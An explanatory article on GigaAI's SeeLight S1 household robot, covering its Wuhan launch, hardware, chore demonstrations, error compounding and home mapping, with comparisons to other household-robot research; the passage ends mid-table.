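# The SeeLight S1 household robot: what GigaAI unveiled in Wuhan in May 2026 and what it can do

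## What did GigaAI unveil in Wuhan on 20 May 2026?

The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1, a household robot, on 20 May 2026 in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China. GigaAI billed the robot as China's first general-purpose household humanoid. It has two arms and a roughly human upper body, rolls on a wheeled base, and takes spoken requests for housework such as cooking, laundry and clearing the table. Its Chinese name is 拾光 S1, and much of the English coverage calls it the Shiguang S1.

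Robots like the S1 are a form of embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a robot's body. Most factory robots repeat pre-programmed movements, which works because each part arrives in the same place every time. Objects in a kitchen change position, so GigaAI controls its robots with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Ye Yun, vice-president for research and development at the company's Wuhan arm, told China Daily that the S1 can understand its surroundings "instead of relying on preset routes or rigid scripts" (republished by People's Daily Online in *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*, 2026).

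### The launch and the two partners

According to ProPakistani's *China Launches Its First General Purpose Household Robot Shiguang S1* (2026), the launch took place in Optics Valley, the popular name for Wuhan's East Lake high-tech zone. Homecrux, a home technology site, called the launch a technology event and credited the Chinese outlet IT Home with the first report. GigaAI also released footage of the robot doing chores, including frying eggs and hanging up laundry.

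GigaAI announced that it would test 100 units in housing for high-tech employees from the end of May, then offer free trials to Wuhan families. It was not yet selling the robot. *wuhan debuts shiguang s1 home humanoid robot* (2026), a short news digest, listed the price, batch size and mass-production date as unannounced.

According to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots That Can Cook, Clean* (2026), GigaAI developed the robot with two partners, the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance. The coverage gives few details about the alliance.

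The provincial authorities set up the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, which opened on 4 June 2025 in an industrial park in Optics Valley and has operated commercially as a company since 3 September 2025. Those dates come from 光明网's *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026), an account of a visit to the centre that was first published in the overseas edition of People's Daily. By June 2026 the centre housed 15 robot-related companies and was in talks with 40 more.

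The centre's third floor would make it a useful partner for a maker of household robots. It has 3,100 square metres of full-size mock settings, dozens in all, including shops, restaurants and homes, where more than a hundred humanoid robots practise under human trainers. In the mock supermarket, the reporter watched a trainer stand behind a robot and use a hand controller to make it pick up a product and drop it into a basket. This is teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, which companies use to collect training data or to help a robot with tasks it cannot do alone. Cameras on the robot's wrists recorded the scene during the movement, and the system logged the path of the joints. Other trainers wore virtual-reality headsets and acted out the chores themselves while motion capture turned their movements into data. 光明网 reported that the floor produces 24,000 usable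 data records a day.

Nobody has published who did what on the S1, so it is hard to say how much of the robot is the partners' work. GigaAI and the centre agreed in October 2025 to build a "data factory" combining recordings from real robots with computer-generated material, according to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*. The centre was also the first customer to receive a GigaAI robot. Based on these dealings, the centre seems more likely to have contributed space, trainers and data than to have helped design the S1.

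### Who is who

The parent company, 极佳视界 (Jijia Shijie), calls itself GigaAI in English and has its headquarters in Beijing. Its Wuhan arm, which handles the S1, goes by several English names. China Daily used Hubei Giga World Robot Co, the news digest of 25 May used Hubei Jijia Shijie Robotics, and others call it Hubei GigaBrain. Some of the confusion probably comes from a pun, since 视界 ("field of vision") sounds exactly like 世界 ("world"). ProPakistani and Homecrux both called the maker GigaBrain, which is also GigaAI's name for the family of AI models that drives its robots. Several unrelated companies are also called GigaAI, as the South African technology magazine Stuff found when it looked for the manufacturer.

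SeeLight is GigaAI's household robot brand, and S1 is its first model. The Chinese brand name, 拾光, combines the characters for "pick up" and "light", the second of which is also the second character in the word for time. A company promotional text, 中华网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), explains the name as meaning that families should pick up again the time that housework uses up. Users call the robot Xiaoguang, roughly "little light". The SeeLight S1 is unrelated to the Astribot S1, another wheeled Chinese household robot made by a different company.

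Huang Guan founded GigaAI and is its chief executive. Zhu Zheng speaks for the S1 in most of the coverage, but reports differ on his job title. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, interviewed him for the state-run Global Times and listed his titles as co-founder, chief scientist and CEO of the SeeLight brand. The company's promotional text lists the same three. However, eWeek and tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots* both called him GigaAI's CEO. Both sites were retelling a South China Morning Post report that drew on Changjiang Daily, a Wuhan newspaper, and someone along that chain seems to have mistaken the brand's CEO for the company's.

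### The machine

Wu Yili (武一力), a China News Service reporter, watched the robot work in a 150-square-metre flat in Optics Valley on 5 June. Most of the known hardware figures come from the report on that visit, 武 (2026), *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*.

| Feature | SeeLight S1 |
|---|---|
| Height | 1.67 m |
| Hands | Grippers |
| Base | Wheeled |
| Floor area | Under one square metre |
| Charging time | 2 hours |
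| Use per charge | 8 hours |

The reporter added that the body is rounded and that the robot moves steadily and almost silently. Two of the figures are imprecise. "Under one square metre" is only an upper limit, and a base close to a metre wide and a metre deep would not fit through an ordinary interior door. The eight-hour figure comes with no description of what the robot does in that time, and a robot that mostly stands idle uses far less power than one that lifts wet laundry.

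Whether the S1 counts as a humanoid depends on how the word is used. The Chinese industry applies it to robots with a human-like upper body on wheels as well as robots that walk. 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), which stays close to the company's own language, calls the S1 a general-purpose humanoid in one passage and a "wheel-and-arm robot" in another.

Wheels make the robot more stable than legs would. A two-legged robot has to balance all the time and may fall if its power fails, whereas a robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright with its motors off. Wheels are also quieter, and they help with running time because legs use energy even while the robot stands at a worktop. However, a wheeled robot cannot climb stairs, so it is confined to one storey unless the building has a lift, and a raised threshold or a toy on the floor can stop it. Some companies in Hubei build robots with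 legs instead. Chubao, one of the robots on show at the Innovation Centre, walks, runs and gets up by itself after being pushed over, which is impressive but does not help much with housework. Zhu told Shen and Du that dancing and flips depend mainly on a robot's "cerebellum", which engineers can train in simulation with fairly mature methods, while housework depends on its "brain".

Grippers involve a similar trade-off. A gripper is essentially a clamp, and the simplest kind has two jaws that open and shut. A fingered hand needs many small motors, each of which can break and each of which the model has to control. With a clamp there is less to learn and less to repair, and a trainer can operate it easily with a hand controller. But a clamp cannot perform everyday actions such as rolling an object between the fingers to turn it round, or holding a jar and loosening its lid with the same hand.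 The robot has to put the object down and grasp it again, or use its other arm. Računalniške novice's *The Astribot S1 humanoid robot will cook and clean for you* (2026) describes a robot with the same two features, an efficient wheeled base that does not climb stairs and two-finger grippers with sensors in place of complex hands. So GigaAI's design is conventional for a robot that has to work indoors for hours.

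GigaAI's plans for the next model, the SeeLight S2, suggest where the S1 falls short. 武 reported that the developers want to cut the volume of the base by 60%, to suit narrow corridors and small flats, and extend battery life by 70%, which would mean between 13 and 14 hours on a charge. They also want a working range 40% larger, so that the robot can fetch things and wipe windows at a height of up to 2.2 metres. A longer reach would normally require a bigger base, because an outstretched arm shifts the robot's weight outwards and the size and weight of the base keep it from tipping. GigaAI has not explained how it plans to extend the reach while shrinking the base.

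GigaAI has not published several of the S1's basic specifications. Without a payload figure, it is unclear whether the arms can lift a full stockpot or only a plate. For comparison, Računalniške novice reports a payload of 10 kilograms per arm for the Astribot. GigaAI has not listed the sensors either. The robot builds a three-dimensional map of a home, so it must be able to measure distance, but whether it uses a laser scanner or depth cameras is unknown. The company has also not named the onboard computer. This matters because a robot with a weak computer has to send its camera images elsewhere for processing and depends on the home's network connection to move.

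### The Maker H01

Before the S1, GigaAI unveiled the Maker H01 in November 2025 and shipped the first unit to the Innovation Centre about two months later. Gasgoo reported that the company intended the H01 for industrial, commercial and domestic settings, and had designed its hardware around AI models from the start. GigaAI has since split its range into SeeLight for homes and Maker for factories.

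The S1 and the H01 look so alike that the magazine Stuff wondered about the connection between them. It found only the H01 on GigaAI's website, listed without figures for strength or weight. GigaAI has not said whether the two robots share a platform, meaning the same frame, motors and base under different covers.

The SeeLight S1 and the H01 probably share a platform, though this is a guess. They look alike, and their launches were six months apart, which is not long to develop a new body from nothing. Housework was also among the H01's intended uses before the SeeLight brand appeared in public. However, a company may give machines a similar look even when they differ inside, and a factory robot that moves boxes needs stronger arms than one that folds shirts. If the platform is shared, GigaAI could spread the cost of common parts over both ranges, and a mechanical fault found in a factory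 would suggest that the home robots might have it too.

### From driving software to robots

GigaAI came to robotics from work on cars. Its founder, Huang Guan, has an engineering doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing and used to lead visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars. According to 智东西, he was later a partner and vice-president for algorithms at another firm. He founded GigaAI in 2023 to build world models, which predict or generate what will happen next in a scene, often as video.

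GigaAI's first well-known simulator, DriveDreamer, generates traffic. Developers need to test self-driving software in rare and dangerous situations, which are slow and risky to collect on real roads. A simulator that can produce them on demand saves a great deal of driving. GigaAI says its customers for this line of work include more than 30 car makers and driving-technology companies.

The step from there to household robots is fairly short. Robot developers lack data even more than car developers do, because millions of cars with cameras are already on the roads, while hardly any homes have robots with arms. If a model can generate plausible footage of a street, a related one might generate similar footage of a gripper picking up a cup, and a robot could learn partly from that. GigaAI released a model for this purpose, GigaWorld-0, in December 2025, a month after it showed the Maker H01.

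humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, citing the American magazine Fast Company, gives 2025 as the company's founding year and names Huawei's investment arm as a backer. The year cannot be right for the parent company, whose DriveDreamer work featured at a computer-vision conference in 2024. Huawei is not among the investors the press named for the 2026 funding rounds, but it may have invested earlier.

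GigaAI raised about 1 billion yuan in March 2026, 1.5 billion in April and a further 1 billion that it announced on 15 June, according to Dou (2026) in *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*. The three rounds total 3.5 billion yuan, or 518 million US dollars. The company puts its valuation above 10 billion yuan, about 1.5 billion dollars. Investors in the June round included Lion Partners Capital of Singapore, a Chinese-Belgian investment fund and the car-parts maker Wanxiang Qianchao.

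GigaAI said it would spend the new money mainly on data and algorithms, its foundation model, and putting more robots into homes and factories. At that point, factory orders were well ahead of household orders. Dou reported about 100 orders for the SeeLight S1, while a single car-parts manufacturer, Longsheng Technology in the eastern city of Wuxi, had just agreed to take 1,000 Maker robots over three years.

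## Which household tasks has the robot been seen doing, and how well?

In GigaAI's promotional video, the S1 does fourteen household jobs over a day. When a reporter visited in June 2026, the robot could do seven tasks, and the reporter's article describes it doing only one of them. The coverage gives no success rate for the S1 in a home, so its skill is hard to judge except from the video, the June visit and the record of similar robots.

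### The promotional video

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial*, describe the video for China Daily. The robot makes the bed, warms bread in a microwave, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, pours milk and puts the food on the table. Once the family has left for work, it loads the washing machine, tidies the bathroom, cleans the toilet, then cleans its grippers with wet wipes. Later it hangs out the laundry, folds the dry clothes, straightens the sofa and tea table, feeds the fish and waters the plants.

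Footage like this is decent evidence that the robot's arms can reach into a toilet bowl and that a gripper can hold a frying pan. It is much weaker evidence of reliability, because a film crew can shoot a chore repeatedly and keep only the take that goes well. A robot that succeeds at a chore one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes. Between cuts, staff can also move the robot into position or set out objects. Viewers cannot tell whether the robot has practised for weeks in the room on screen.

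It is just as hard to judge how fast a robot works and whether a person is controlling it. In the summer of 2026, Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up with fewer than ten employees, released videos of a robot that mopped a floor, stopped to pick up a piece of rubbish and washed its own hands. According to 量子位's *“天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026), a person controlled the robot remotely in all of them, which the writer learned only from the comments. The writer still gave Tau credit for showing the footage at normal speed, since most home-robot demonstrations are played at double speed or faster, and some at four times normal speed.

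GigaAI's claims suggest that the S1 isn't teleoperated. Ye Yun told Chen and Liu that the robot completes long, multistep housework independently and keeps working when someone deliberately disrupts it. But he was describing the robot's abilities in general, and the China Daily article includes no company statement on whether an operator helped during filming, how many takes each chore needed, whether anyone sped up the footage or how long the robot had rehearsed in that home.

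At least one scene in the video seems to show more than the robot could ordinarily do. The video ends with the S1 feeding fish and watering plants, but in early June the project manager, Shang Dengke, told 武 that the team was still teaching it to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and tidy toys. A remote operator may have controlled the robot, the take may have been lucky, or the skill may have worked with one fish tank but not yet been finished in the developers' view. A chore's appearance in the video therefore does not mean that a household could have asked the robot to do it that month.

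### The demonstration on 5 June

The June visit is better evidence because a journalist gave the instruction and timed the result. In the flat in Optics Valley, 武 asked the robot to fetch some bread and then heat chicken wings in the microwave, and the food reached the table in under eight minutes. That includes the microwave's running time, which the article does not give separately. If the wings needed three minutes, the robot spent up to five minutes fetching, carrying and opening doors, which would probably take a person one or two.

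Shen and Du, who cite China News Service for the demonstration, instead give the spoken request as "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast." To follow that request, the robot would have to decide what breakfast consists of, unless its developers had decided beforehand. The request that 武 reports making was much easier because it named both foods and the appliance. The two requests may both have been part of the visit.

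Shen and Du also mention a second S1 working in the flat. It took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe, while the first robot went on to clear the table and load a dishwasher. Shen and Du call the flat a model apartment and say the robots had trained there for less than a month.

So the robots were working in rooms they had practised in. That makes the demonstration a poor test of whether they can cope with objects or rooms that were not in the training data, which is called generalisation. The S1 can map an unfamiliar flat by itself, but a map that locates the microwave doesn't show how its door opens.

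According to 武, the robot could complete seven subtasks on its own, including heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning tabletops. "Washing dishes" probably means loading the dishwasher, since that is what Shen and Du describe. The article does not name the other three subtasks. They may include some of the other chores in the video, but not all of them, because the video shows more than three.

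| Chore | Promotional video | Accounts of the June demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Heating food in a microwave | Bread | Chicken wings |
| Folding clothes | Yes | Yes |
| Clearing or tidying a table | Yes | Yes |
| Loading a dishwasher | No | Yes |
| Frying tomatoes and eggs | Yes | No |
| Making a bed | Yes | No |
| Cleaning a toilet | Yes | No |
| Hanging out laundry | Yes | No |
| Feeding fish | Yes | No, still in training |

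The messiest chores, such as frying eggs and cleaning toilets, are missing from the June accounts. Eggs change shape as they cook, hot oil spatters, and a toilet brush spreads dirt to whatever it touches next. A microwave is much easier for a robot to use because it has a hinged door and a flat plate, and nothing inside needs attention while it runs.

武 reports that heating food in the microwave involves a dozen or so steps, such as grasping, opening and closing doors, and timing, and that each step needed more than a thousand training runs. That comes to at least 12,000 runs for one subtask. If the other six subtasks were equally long, the total would be about 84,000 runs. At a minute per run, two robots would have had to practise for more than 23 hours a day to finish in a month.

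More likely, much of the training happened elsewhere or served several chores at once. A robot that has learned to pull open one hinged door needs less training to open the next. Some of the runs may also have taken place in simulation or in the mock homes at the Innovation Centre. 武 does not say what counted as a run, and a thousand recordings of a human operator are quite different from a thousand attempts by the robot.

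A month later the list had grown only a little. 房, 龙 and colleagues (2026) reported in *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？*, an article for Science and Technology Daily, that the S1 could sort and fold clothes, fetch and put away tableware, tidy a kitchen, return objects to their places on a table, carry things between rooms and do some long tasks involving companionship. The robot had been in its test housing since 31 May. The article does not describe the reporters watching any of these tasks, and GigaAI supplied its photographs of the robot, so the list is probably the company's own. It leaves out the frying and the toilet task shown in the video.

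Other companies gave live demonstrations of similar difficulty that summer. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Moz1, a robot made by the Chinese company Spirit AI (千寻智能), responded to "tidy the living room" by putting a cola in a fridge and a bowl in a dishwasher. But *机器人进家：理想是“管家”，现实落地先陪娃* (胡, 2026) reports that staff from Spirit AI and from Fourier, another exhibitor, said the housework on their stands was only a demo and that they were not yet considering homes. GigaAI was more unusual for its willingness to put robots into flats than for what its robot could do at its best.

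### The complaints in Global Times

Shen and Du's article also cites "some media reports" on robot housekeeping services, but it doesn't name the outlets or the robot, so the reports can't be taken as findings about the S1. Users reportedly found that tidying four books could take more than five minutes, that folding one garment often took over ten, and that the robot sometimes spilled water when it tried to grasp a mug.

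The robot in the 7 June article was probably not the S1. GigaAI had not yet opened its family trials, and the S1 had been in test housing for a week. Another Chinese company, X Square Robot (自变量), was already sending robots to paying customers with the home-services platform 58 Daojia. 梁 (2026) explains in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* that a customer who paid 149 yuan for three hours got a human cleaner, a robot and an engineer. The fee covered the cleaner's work, and the robot did what it could. 梁 concedes that such a robot may put slippers in the kitchen or stop halfway through wiping a table to "think".

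Complaints about X Square's service closely resemble the ones in Global Times. According to 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026), people who tried it found that the robot could pause for minutes over a simple movement while tidying a desk and failed to find the shoe cabinet. Work that took the cleaner a minute could take the robot half an hour. But 金角财经 published this eight days after Global Times, so it cannot be the original report. Neither it nor 梁 mentions the four books or the ten-minute garment. It is reasonable to guess that those figures are connected with X Square. Shen and Du's article doesn't connect them with the S1, so they should not count against it.

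They do give an idea of what was normal for home robots in mid-2026. Books are slow to pick up because a gripper can't get under the edge of a book lying flat on a table. Beijing Daily's *图书整理员的活儿，机器人全包了！* (2026) describes a task at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August, where robots had to clear five flat books from a desk in a Beijing school library. One robot with grippers pushed each book until part of it stuck out over the edge of the desk, then gripped it. Another lifted the books with a suction cup on its arm. The S1 has grippers, so it would probably need to push the books first too, which takes several movements instead of one.

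### How small errors add up

Long chores are hard for robots partly because every step has to succeed. The S1's food heating takes roughly twelve steps. If each step of a twelve-step task succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹². That is about 89% when *p* is 0.99 and 54% when *p* is 0.95, so a robot that looks very capable on a single step can still fail at the whole task nearly half the time.

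The robot does much better if it can detect a failure and try again. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and the robot detects a failure with probability *d* and can retry each step once. The step then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. The first term is the chance that the first attempt works, and the second is the chance that it fails, the robot detects the failure, and the second attempt works.

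| Success rate of each step | Whole task, no retries | One retry, half of failures noticed | One retry, all failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 51% | 89% |
| 95% | 54% | 73% | 97% |
| 99% | 89% | 94% | 99.9% |

A robot that completes each step 90% of the time, but notices and retries every failure, does as well as one that succeeds 99% of the time and never checks. Retries also add little work, since a twelve-step task needs an average of only 0.6 extra attempts at 95% success per step. Noticing the failure is harder. If the gripper closes on air and the robot does not register it, the robot may continue with the task and run the microwave empty.

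The calculation overstates the benefit of retries for two reasons. Some failures can't be undone, such as spilling a mug of water on the floor or dropping an egg on the hob. A second attempt also often fails for the same reason as the first. If glare from a window makes the robot misjudge where a handle is, it may reach for the same wrong spot again. Ye's claim that the S1 carries on after deliberate disruption is one of GigaAI's more important claims about it, because it implies some ability to recover. But someone moving a plate is an obvious disturbance, and it would be more useful to know how often the robot notices its own mistakes.

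One successful demonstration does little to show which row of the table fits the robot. Without retries, a robot that completes each step 95% of the time would finish the chicken wings about half the time, so a visitor could easily see it succeed and leave impressed. The video's routine is a harder test. Even if each of its fourteen jobs succeeded 97% of the time, the robot would finish all of them on only about 65% of days.

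For comparison, the American company Figure AI published results in September 2026 for a robot that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes absent from its training data. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026) reports that the robot completed about 56% of the full tasks. If each task had twelve steps and the robot never retried, it would have succeeded at about 95% of the steps it attempted. Liu Shaoshan, who heads the embodied intelligence centre at a research institute in Shenzhen, told 龚 that the result still needed independent confirmation and was clearly short of commercial reliability, but he also saw progress in generalisation. GigaAI's own success rates come from laboratory tests of its newer models, so they are weak evidence of how well the S1 performed in the Wuhan flat.

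### Dancing robots and household robots

Humanoid robots in China were dancing on television and running marathons well before anyone trusted them to handle household objects such as mugs. In remarks that Shen and Du take from the magazine Vista, Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains the gap with Moravec's paradox, which is that playing Go or solving mathematical problems can be easier for a machine than grasping an object or folding clothes. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the paradox in the 1980s and attributed it to evolution. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and do not notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, he argued, and feels hard because humans are not especially good at it.

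The shortage of training data is a more practical explanation, since very little online material records physical details such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass. Chen Yihao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Fang and colleagues that collecting enough data for a general household robot could take more than a hundred years at the traditional pace.

Zhu Zheng says that dancing needs a "cerebellum" and housework needs a "brain". Shen and Du print this close to Moravec's argument, but the two differ. Moravec considered movement as a whole difficult, whereas Zhu says the difficulty lies in understanding a home, planning and adapting.

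Zhu is largely right about choreographed dancing. A dance on a flat stage depends mainly on the robot's own body and the floor, and engineers can simulate both well. The robot can fall a million times in simulation without damaging any hardware. Cloth and cluttered shelves are much harder to simulate, and Gong says simulated data is a poor substitute for real data when tasks involve soft objects or complicated contact.

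A wheeled robot with grippers, built by Lingyu Intelligent (灵御智能), hands out food and drink samples in a Beijing supermarket. Zhou Baizhen, the company's head of marketing, told 孟 (2026), in *有了工牌的机器人，什么时候真正“顶班”*, that a remote operator controls it for 40 minutes and then it dances by itself for half an hour. Zhou also worried that other firms were overstating their robots' autonomy, and that buyers would later discover that people were operating them.

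The contrast is less useful for explaining why housework is difficult. A robot that spills water while reaching for a mug has usually understood the request and planned correctly, but failed in the grasp. Ye gives a similar example to 房 and colleagues. A robot asked to pass a glass of water can fully understand the sentence, but it must still locate the glass in three dimensions, choose how firmly to hold it, keep it level and let go only when the other person has a grip. Much of that is fine control of force and movement, which seems closer to the cerebellum in Zhu's scheme. Performances can also be unscripted. At a trade fair in Wuzhen in November, 龚 saw humanoid robots play badminton with visitors, which requires reacting to a shuttlecock whose path isn't planned in advance.

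The library contest in August separated brain from body more cleanly, because teams could steer their robots by remote control, though the judges then halved the points for each task. A human operator did the understanding and planning for one two-legged robot with fingered hands, but it still dropped a book on the floor. The operator may have had a poor view or no sense of touch, but a lack of intelligence was not the problem. Zhu's company sells the software that he calls the brain. The S1 has wheels, so it doesn't have to balance on legs, but it still has to pick up the book with its grippers.

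## How does it learn the layout of a home?

The SeeLight S1 reportedly makes its own three-dimensional map when it first enters a home and recognises where the furniture stands, according to 武, the reporter who visited the flat in Optics Valley. If the layout changes later, the user tells the robot to "relearn the environment", and it updates within a few minutes without a visit from an engineer.

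This is probably the company's own description. The article does not mention anyone moving furniture during the visit.

Ye Yun, the head of research and development, gave Chen and Liu a rather different account. He said that when someone rearranges the furniture, the robot perceives and interprets its surroundings again in real time, adjusts its actions and completes its tasks.

A robot that did all of this in real time would hardly need a spoken command and several minutes. But the two accounts could both be true if the S1 uses a stored map to drive around the home and live camera images to handle objects. GigaAI has not published its method, so this is a guess, but the timing fits. For example, a robot scanning a flat along a 60-metre route at 0.3 metres per second would take three minutes and 20 seconds.

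Ye's claim is easy to believe when an object has moved a few centimetres, and much harder to believe when it has moved to another room. Suppose the map places the microwave on the counter beside the sink. If someone pushes it 20 centimetres to the left, the robot can park in the usual spot, find the door with its cameras and adjust its arm. If someone moves it to the opposite counter, the robot may still spot it, but has to drive to a new position to reach it. If the microwave is in another room, the cameras show an empty counter, and the robot has to search the flat or wait for the command to relearn it.

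### From a scan to a parking spot

Robots usually build such a map using simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The robot has to estimate its own position while it builds the map, because it needs the map to work out where it is and needs its position to add a wall in the right place.

The robot makes a rough estimate of its position by counting the turns of its wheels, which gives the distance and direction of travel. Small errors accumulate, though. If the heading is off by one degree, the estimated position is about nine centimetres to one side after five metres. So the robot also measures its distance to walls and furniture, with a laser scanner or a depth camera, and shifts its estimate until the new measurements line up with the map so far.

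The robot can make a larger correction when it returns to a familiar place. Suppose it drives down a hallway and back to the same doorway, and its wheels record 5.0 metres on the way out and 4.8 metres on the way back. If both figures are equally reliable, the best estimate of the hallway's length *L* minimises (*L* − 5.0)² + (*L* − 4.8)², which gives 4.9 metres. A real system solves the same kind of problem for many positions at once.

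At this point the map contains only shapes. To find a microwave, the robot needs a semantic map, which also has labels for objects and rooms. A neural network picks out the microwave in a camera image, a depth measurement gives its distance, and the robot combines that with its own position to place the label on the map. If the robot is at (3.0, 2.0) on the floor plan, in metres, and the microwave is 1.5 metres away along the first axis, the label goes at (4.5, 2.0). Any error in the robot's position carries over to the label. The robot can label a room by its contents, since a room with a hob and a fridge is almost certainly a kitchen.

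Some newer systems don't use a fixed list of labels. In a conference talk, the robotics researcher Mahi Shafiullah described a memory that gives every point in space a set of numbers representing what is there. A robot can then search the memory for an object by its description. Shafiullah pointed out that such a memory goes out of date as the world changes, including when the robot itself moves something, such as a bag. He presented DynaMem, which updates its memory while the robot is working. If GigaAI uses something similar, Ye's claim about real time could apply to whole rooms as well as to the objects in front of the cameras.

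Once the microwave is on the map, the robot can plan a route to it. A common method divides the floor into small squares and marks the blocked ones. It then widens every obstacle by half the robot's width, so the planner can treat the robot as a single point. Finally, it searches for the shortest route through the free squares.

The robot also has to choose where to stop. If, for example, its arm reaches 80 centimetres forward from the shoulder and the plate in the microwave is 50 centimetres behind the front edge of the counter, the shoulder can be at most 30 centimetres from that edge. A parking error of 10 centimetres would use up a third of that distance. Parking closer leaves less room for the microwave door, which swings out towards the robot.

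A robot that stops in the wrong place can fail at a task its arms could otherwise do. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) reports tests on a real mobile robot, with ten attempts per task. One method, ACT, succeeded only 10% of the time, which the researchers attributed to inaccurate navigation. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because an arm trained to grasp from one distance may fail from another.

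### What a robot vacuum's map contains

Robot vacuum cleaners have mapped homes for years. Dyson describes a model that scans the home with lidar, a laser system for measuring distance, and keeps mapping while it cleans. Cheaper machines do something similar. In the 2026 talk *hacking a cheap robot vac with open source sw*, the speaker explained that his vacuum stores its map as a bitmap, a grid of pixels, and that an algorithm guesses which parts are rooms.

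Some vacuums also show furniture on the map, though not always correctly. eufy's *What Should I Do If My S2 Robot’s Map or Furniture Display Is Inaccurate*, a help page for a vacuum unrelated to the planned SeeLight S2, attributes errors to lighting, reflective surfaces, obstacles and the limits of object recognition. It adds that the map improves with more cleaning runs and that users can correct it by hand in an app. The S1 probably faces the same difficulties, particularly in kitchens, which have many reflective steel and glass surfaces.

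The main difference between the S1's map and a robot vacuum's is height. A vacuum's map shows a kitchen counter as floor it cannot enter, and normally omits whatever stands on top. Moving the microwave to another counter therefore doesn't affect the vacuum's map, but it makes the S1's map wrong. A robot that fetches things and puts them away also needs to record how high each surface is, where doors have room to open and which cupboard holds the plates. It has far more to keep up to date, and the location of the plates changes much more often than that of the walls.

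People also get in the way of the sensors. At the trade fair in Wuzhen in November 2026, China Mobile showed a robot dog that is supposed to find lost objects with its camera and lead its owner to them. 龚 reports that the demonstration of this function did not go smoothly because of the crowds in the hall. A family kitchen is less crowded, but a child or a dog can still block the view.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

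A perfect map would only help the robot reach the microwave. The robot still has to use its cameras and what it has learned elsewhere to work out whether the door has a handle or a release button and how hard to pull.

In *MobileManiBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that move around and handle objects, a model succeeded 59.6% of the time with familiar objects in familiar scenes, but only 28.2% when both were new. With only the colour image from the head camera and no view from the wrist cameras, the success rate was 7.9%. This suggests that a robot needs a live close-up of what it is grasping, even if it has a good overall picture of the room.

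The American company Physical Intelligence has published one of the more detailed studies in real homes. Its robots resemble the S1, with two arms, simple grippers and a wheeled base. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model trained on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, plus a much larger amount from other robots and the web. The researchers then tested the model in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each task.

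The robots did consistently well, but the scoring was generous. They got credit for each completed step, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's web summary of the work, lists average subtask success rates of 83% for full cleaning tasks and 94% for moving named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer. A robot with an independent 83% chance of clearing each of four dishes would clear all four only 47% of the time.

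Black and colleagues also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 and tested each version in mock homes that it had not trained in. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version with 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves, so practice in many other homes can apparently replace practice in the home where the robot will work. Data from fixed robot arms in other homes and similar places also helped. Without it, success with unfamiliar kinds of objects fell from 94% to 31%.

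All of this worked without a stored map. The model set the wheel speeds and arm positions directly from camera images and the robot's own joint positions, 50 times a second, with no separate route planner or collision detection. That is enough when the sink is a few steps away. But Black and colleagues acknowledge that the model has little memory, and suggest that more would help it move between rooms or remember where objects are stored. They also found that the robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. A year later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported a model that could combine skills from different tasks to use new kitchen appliances, which is closer to what a robot needs to operate an unfamiliar microwave.

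Sunday, which makes the household robot Memo, took an approach closer to GigaAI's description of the S1. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) describes a model that receives a 3D map of each new home, because it has no other way to locate the dining table and dishwasher. The company trained the model with maps of many different homes so that it would learn to read a map instead of memorising particular houses. Sunday then tested it in a series of Airbnb rentals, where the robot navigated around tables, picked up utensils and carried plates to the dishwasher. These tests show that the method can work, but the company doesn't report how often it succeeded.

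Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday, told the Florida television station WFTV that his team had used 3D scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data. He argued that a robot carrying a plate from the table to the dishwasher needs a lasting representation of the home, because objects and whole rooms leave the camera's view. This is a good reason to give the S1 a stored map as well as live vision, but it is unclear whether GigaAI has a comparably large collection of scans.

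Sunday's next model produced a much stronger result on a narrower task. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the robot successfully folded and stacked garments in 99.1% of 785 attempts in unfamiliar homes, without extra training there. The median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. The robot worked beside a bed, with the clothes on it or in a basket nearby, so the test is little evidence of whether the robot could find a wardrobe two rooms away.

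These percentages are hard to compare, because the tests count different things. The table includes the Figure AI result that 龚 reports.

| Model or company | Task in unfamiliar rooms | Unit of success | Success rate |
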